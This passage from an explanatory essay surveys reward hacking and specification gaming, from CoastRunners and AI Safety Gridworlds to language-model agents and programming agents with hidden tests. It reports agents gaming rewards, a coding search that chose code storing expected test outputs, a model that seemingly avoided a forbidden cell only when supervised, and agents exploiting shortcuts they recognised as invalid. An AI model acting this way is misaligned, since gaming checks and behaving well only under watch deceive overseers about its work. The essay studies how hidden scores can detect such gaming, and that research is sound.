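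There appears to be no documented case of an agent winning an ARC-AGI-3 level through a bug or a route the designers hadn't intended. The report discusses a hypothetical case in which an agent finds a two-action exploit for a level that takes people 20 actions. The squared ratio would be 100, but the cap reduces it to 1.15. This keeps one odd level from dominating the average, but the agent still gets more than full credit for it, and an agent that found such exploits on every level would score 100%. To distinguish it from an agent that had understood the games, someone would have to watch the replays, which the foundation publishes with its results.

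## CoastRunners and tests with a second, hidden score

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't tell players what counts as winning. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, that is obvious, but the score doesn't measure it. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for their progress around it.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from this score and abandoned the race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

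OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games because its researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent scored higher than human players, so it counted as superhuman at racing under that benchmark.

Anyone watching could see the mismatch in CoastRunners, because people know the purpose of a race without seeing the score. The treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge is harder to spot. Players are supposed to collect gems in that room, so the agent looks successful until someone who knows the game notices that the level should have ended.

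OpenAI mentions no bug in CoastRunners, so the loop is a score exploit. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame the loop on badly designed reward shaping, in which the targets serve as bonuses on the way to the finish. This is only partly right, because shaping adds bonuses to a reward for the actual goal, and OpenAI mentions no points for finishing.

### A boat race with two scores

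Designers can detect this kind of mismatch automatically if they write down what they want as a second score and hide it from the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this in nine small grid worlds. In each, the agent receives a reward $R$, while a hidden *performance function* $R^*$ measures how well it does what the designers want. In effect, $R^*$ is a version of $U$ written as code.

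One of the grid worlds is a simplified CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and every other cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gains 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden score is the number of clockwise laps minus the number of counterclockwise laps.

A boat that sails properly enters an arrow cell on every second step, so it earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points. A boat can earn just as much by repeatedly stepping back out of one arrow cell and entering it again.

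| Behavior over 100 steps | Arrow cells entered correctly | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail clockwise | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Step on and off one arrow | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Push against a wall | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Sail counterclockwise | 0 | −100 | −12.5 |

The first two behaviors also earn the same reward at each step, alternating between +2 and −1, so they tie even if the agent values early rewards more than late ones. The reward is misspecified because an agent can maximize it without making progress, although cheating doesn't earn more reward than racing here, unlike in CoastRunners.

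Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for 1 million steps per run. Both learned to go back and forth instead of completing the race, perhaps because this requires the right move in only two cells, compared with eight for a lap. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used PPO on the same track. Its agents behaved well when trained on the hidden score, but an agent trained only on the visible reward found the exploit on its own. PPO could evidently learn to race, so the problem was the reward.

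Leike and colleagues point out that the arrow bonuses are not potential-based. Potential-based bonuses would cancel out over each lap, so every behavior in the table would score about −100. This would stop the cheating, but it would also remove any reason to race. The designers could instead take back 3 points whenever the boat leaves an arrow cell backward. Proper sailing would still earn 50 points, and stepping on and off one arrow would earn −100.

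Leike and colleagues defend judging agents by a score that the agents never see. They argue that designers of real systems will also make mistakes in their rewards, and they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective instead of its letter. They don't blame A2C or Rainbow, which have no mechanism for doing so. Such a test may seem unfair to the agent, but that objection matters less if the hidden score is used to test the reward instead.

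### Language models on the same track

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grid worlds to text and had language models play them. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't describe the goal or the rewards. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so the highest possible reward in the boat race was 25. The hidden score here is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counterclockwise ones. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the rules.

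| Player | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sailing | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect cheating | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B, trained on the reward | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed almost perfectly without being told to. In one recorded episode, GPT-5-mini got stuck going back and forth between two cells after step 36, even though its reasoning mentioned this. Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost about 20 points. Çağatan and Zhao also call this result a clear exploit, but exploiting the arrows would have gained points, so the model was just playing badly. Its hidden score rose to 22 when it was prompted to complete laps.

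The last row shows the effect of reinforcement learning on two smaller models. Before training, they did badly on both scores. Afterward, they earned almost the maximum reward but made no progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found the exploit at once and never tried a full lap. But better exploration can't fix a reward that is nearly the same for racing and cheating, and a full lap could have earned the models at most about 3 points more than they already had.

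Another test with a hidden score is a grid world where a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. In the visible score, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on that cell only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Reaching the goal earns 50 points minus 1 per step, so an agent that always took the shortcut would average less than 50 − 15 = 35 on the visible score.

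The 14B model averaged about 40, so it must have avoided the cell at least some of the time when the supervisor was there. Its hidden score was about 25, and that difference of 15 is what one would expect if it took the shortcut in every unsupervised episode. Judging by these scores, the model seems to have found the safe path and used it only when supervised, although Çağatan and Zhao write that training never finds it. The 7B model scored lower on both, at about 25 and 10 in its better runs, so the larger model's extra ability also improved its hidden score.

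### More capable agents and misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested more broadly whether more capable agents do worse under a faulty reward. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and measured performance with a separate "true" reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether true performance fell as the networks grew, and if so, whether the fall was sudden.

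| Environment | What was wrong with the reward | True performance fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalized acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalized lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | used average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measured speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID policy | gave health too little weight | no | no |
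| COVID policy | ignored political cost | yes | yes |
| Atari game Riverraid | penalized movement too little | no | no |
| Atari game Riverraid | penalized shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose | used health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a highway, and its reward is the average speed of all cars. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic didn't have to slow down.

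Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, all with 5.4 kilometers to travel. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone drives at 27 meters a second, the average speed is 27 and each trip takes 200 seconds. If it stays on the ramp for an hour and the others drive at 30, the average speed rises to 600/21 = 28.6, but the average trip takes at least (20 × 180 + 3,600)/21 = 343 seconds. The reward improves because it is based on average speed, and the stranded car is only one of the 21 cars in that average.

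Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a *phase transition*. Extrapolating from the results for smaller networks would not have predicted it. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, even where agents exploited the difference between them. A score can therefore track good play quite well among ordinary agents and still fail to do so among the strongest ones.

The Riverraid results were more reassuring. In one task, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, shot less and reached more checkpoints, so both measures rose. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. In the other Riverraid task, longer training eventually reduced true performance,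 but larger networks did not.

These results make it plausible that stronger exploration can make a misspecified reward more harmful, but they don't test it directly. Pan and colleagues varied network size, training time, how precisely agents could act and how accurately they could observe, but they did not compare exploration methods. A larger network can represent more policies, while better exploration changes which of them the agent discovers. A direct test would keep the network and reward the same, compare random exploration with a method such as Go-Explore, and record a hidden score for both. Motif's result on NetHack's Oracle task came close to such a test, because better exploration led agents to the hallucination exploit, but Motif also changed the reward.

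### Hidden tests for programming agents

Recent work on programming agents gives more direct evidence about search. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database or a compiler. The agents could run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. The written instructions covered everything in the hidden tests. The measure of reward hacking was

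$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

A search program used the visible tests to decide which version of the code an agent should develop further. In one run, an agent had written a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead chose a version that stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. As with the lamp in the parcel corridor, the search raised the score by abandoning the behavior the designers wanted.

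On average, longer search did not reliably reduce the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. The effect of the search method depended on the agent. With tree search, Codex got its best hidden scores, but OpenCode had its largest gap.

Zhao and colleagues also found that stronger models had smaller gaps, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. This is partly because the gap measures more than exploitation. A weak model may write features that work alone but fail together because it can't design the whole program. Zhao and colleagues classified few of the failures as deliberate exploits.

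Other studies suggest task difficulty matters too. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less on programming problems, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in text games so that a program could check whether models used them. For most models and games, harder tasks led to more cheating. A stronger model may therefore look better behaved on a fixed test because the test is easier for it.

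Sudden shifts like those Pan and colleagues saw also occur in programming. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that reward hacking appeared only in models that were above a certain size and could anticipate what the checker would accept.

An agent also has to come across an exploit before training can reinforce it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a faulty check and used the true reward only for evaluation. Most standard models did not learn to exploit the check. Many did if they were first trained on examples that included cheating, and a larger share of these examples made the cheating start earlier and become more common. The examples showed the models the exploit, much as a human demonstration shows an agent how to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

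Some agents exploit a test even though they recognize that the result is invalid. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and classified 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to validity reduced that share by only 6.2 percentage points.

### When a loophole counts as success

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same ingenuity can be a success or a failure, depending on whether the task was specified correctly. Their example of success is Move 37, a surprising move that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so an unexpected way of winning was welcome.

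Krakovna and colleagues illustrate failure with a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. This was a clever way to raise the bottom face, but a weaker algorithm might have missed it and produced something closer to stacking. They therefore expect correct specifications to matter more as algorithms improve. They place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

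They apply the same reasoning to benchmarks. They consider the use of a loophole in an Atari game "unimportant in this context" because the games test whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective. On this view, the CoastRunners agent did what a learning algorithm should do, and the people who chose its reward made the mistake.

This is a fair description of the algorithm, but benchmarks usually test something more specific than the ability to raise a score. OpenAI used CoastRunners to test racing, and researchers use Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration. A loophole is unimportant only if finding and using it requires the ability being tested. Triggering the treasure room curse takes some exploration, because the agent first has to reach the room, but collecting each further gem takes none. A run with 200 extra gems would score 100,000 points more than a run with 100 extra gems without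 exploring any better.

Krakovna and colleagues also treat simulator bugs as specification problems, because the designers wrongly assumed that the simulator would behave as intended. One simulated robot was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. This explains why such bugs matter outside simulators, since real systems also rest on unchecked assumptions. But when repairing a benchmark, it still helps to know whether to fix the simulator or change the reward.

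### A hidden score for Montezuma's Revenge

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the Atari score as the hidden measure and trained agents on a learned reward instead. A neural network learned this reward by predicting which of two short clips a judge would prefer, and the agent maximized it. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the network couldn't read it.

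They then took the reward network from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed. When judges kept comparing new clips during training, exploits did not persist, because the judges could mark them as bad once they appeared. In these experiments, the misspecified reward could be detected from the game score because the score was not itself the reward.

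For agents trained on the game score, researchers would need a different hidden measure, such as the number of levels an agent completes without using a known bug. An agent that collected 100 gems in the cursed treasure room of level 1 would earn 100,000 points from them, but its hidden score would be 0. Ecoffet and colleagues did something similar when they used level numbers to filter out cursed routes before training.

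Counting only completed levels would be too coarse a score for weaker agents. The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the first level, so it would usually score 0, the same as an agent that never moved. Researchers could add 1/24 for each room found in an unfinished level, which would give this agent 0.92. They could also stop counting after level 3, since later levels are nearly identical and mostly test speed and endurance.

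People would also disagree about what counts as proper play. Waiting for the first key to reappear seems legitimate, but it was once described as exploiting an emulator flaw. Dying on purpose is harder to judge. Ibarz and colleagues found that people judging clips of Montezuma's Revenge penalized death, which the game's score does not. This was part of the reason the agent scored worse. That result is a failure if the score defines good play, but someone who wants an agent to avoid danger might prefer the human judgments. Reporting deaths separately would let readers decide.

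If code can measure what researchers want, they could also train agents directly on that measure, such as the level count. But the level count would then no longer be an independent check, and a bug that let an agent skip levels would raise both the reward and the count. Go-Explore with domain knowledge already has this problem to some extent, because its search is designed to favor cells on higher levels.

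Even if no agent trains on a hidden score, researchers who publish it will start choosing methods that do well on it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) therefore keeps some of its evaluation data and parts of its grader behind an access agreement. Keeping a test private is difficult when the game's rooms have been public for four decades. *HackAtari* notes that the standard Atari games have no variations for testing misaligned behavior, and it creates variations by overwriting the console's memory. Researchers could use this method to make altered versions and keep some of them private, including one in which the treasure room always ends on time. An agent that relied on the curse would lose most of its points in that version, while one that played normally would lose few.

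Such tests would still catch only faults that someone had thought to look for. Leike and colleagues make the same point about their grid worlds, which can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none. In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan found a new bug in Montezuma's Revenge that a list of known bugs from a year earlier would have missed.
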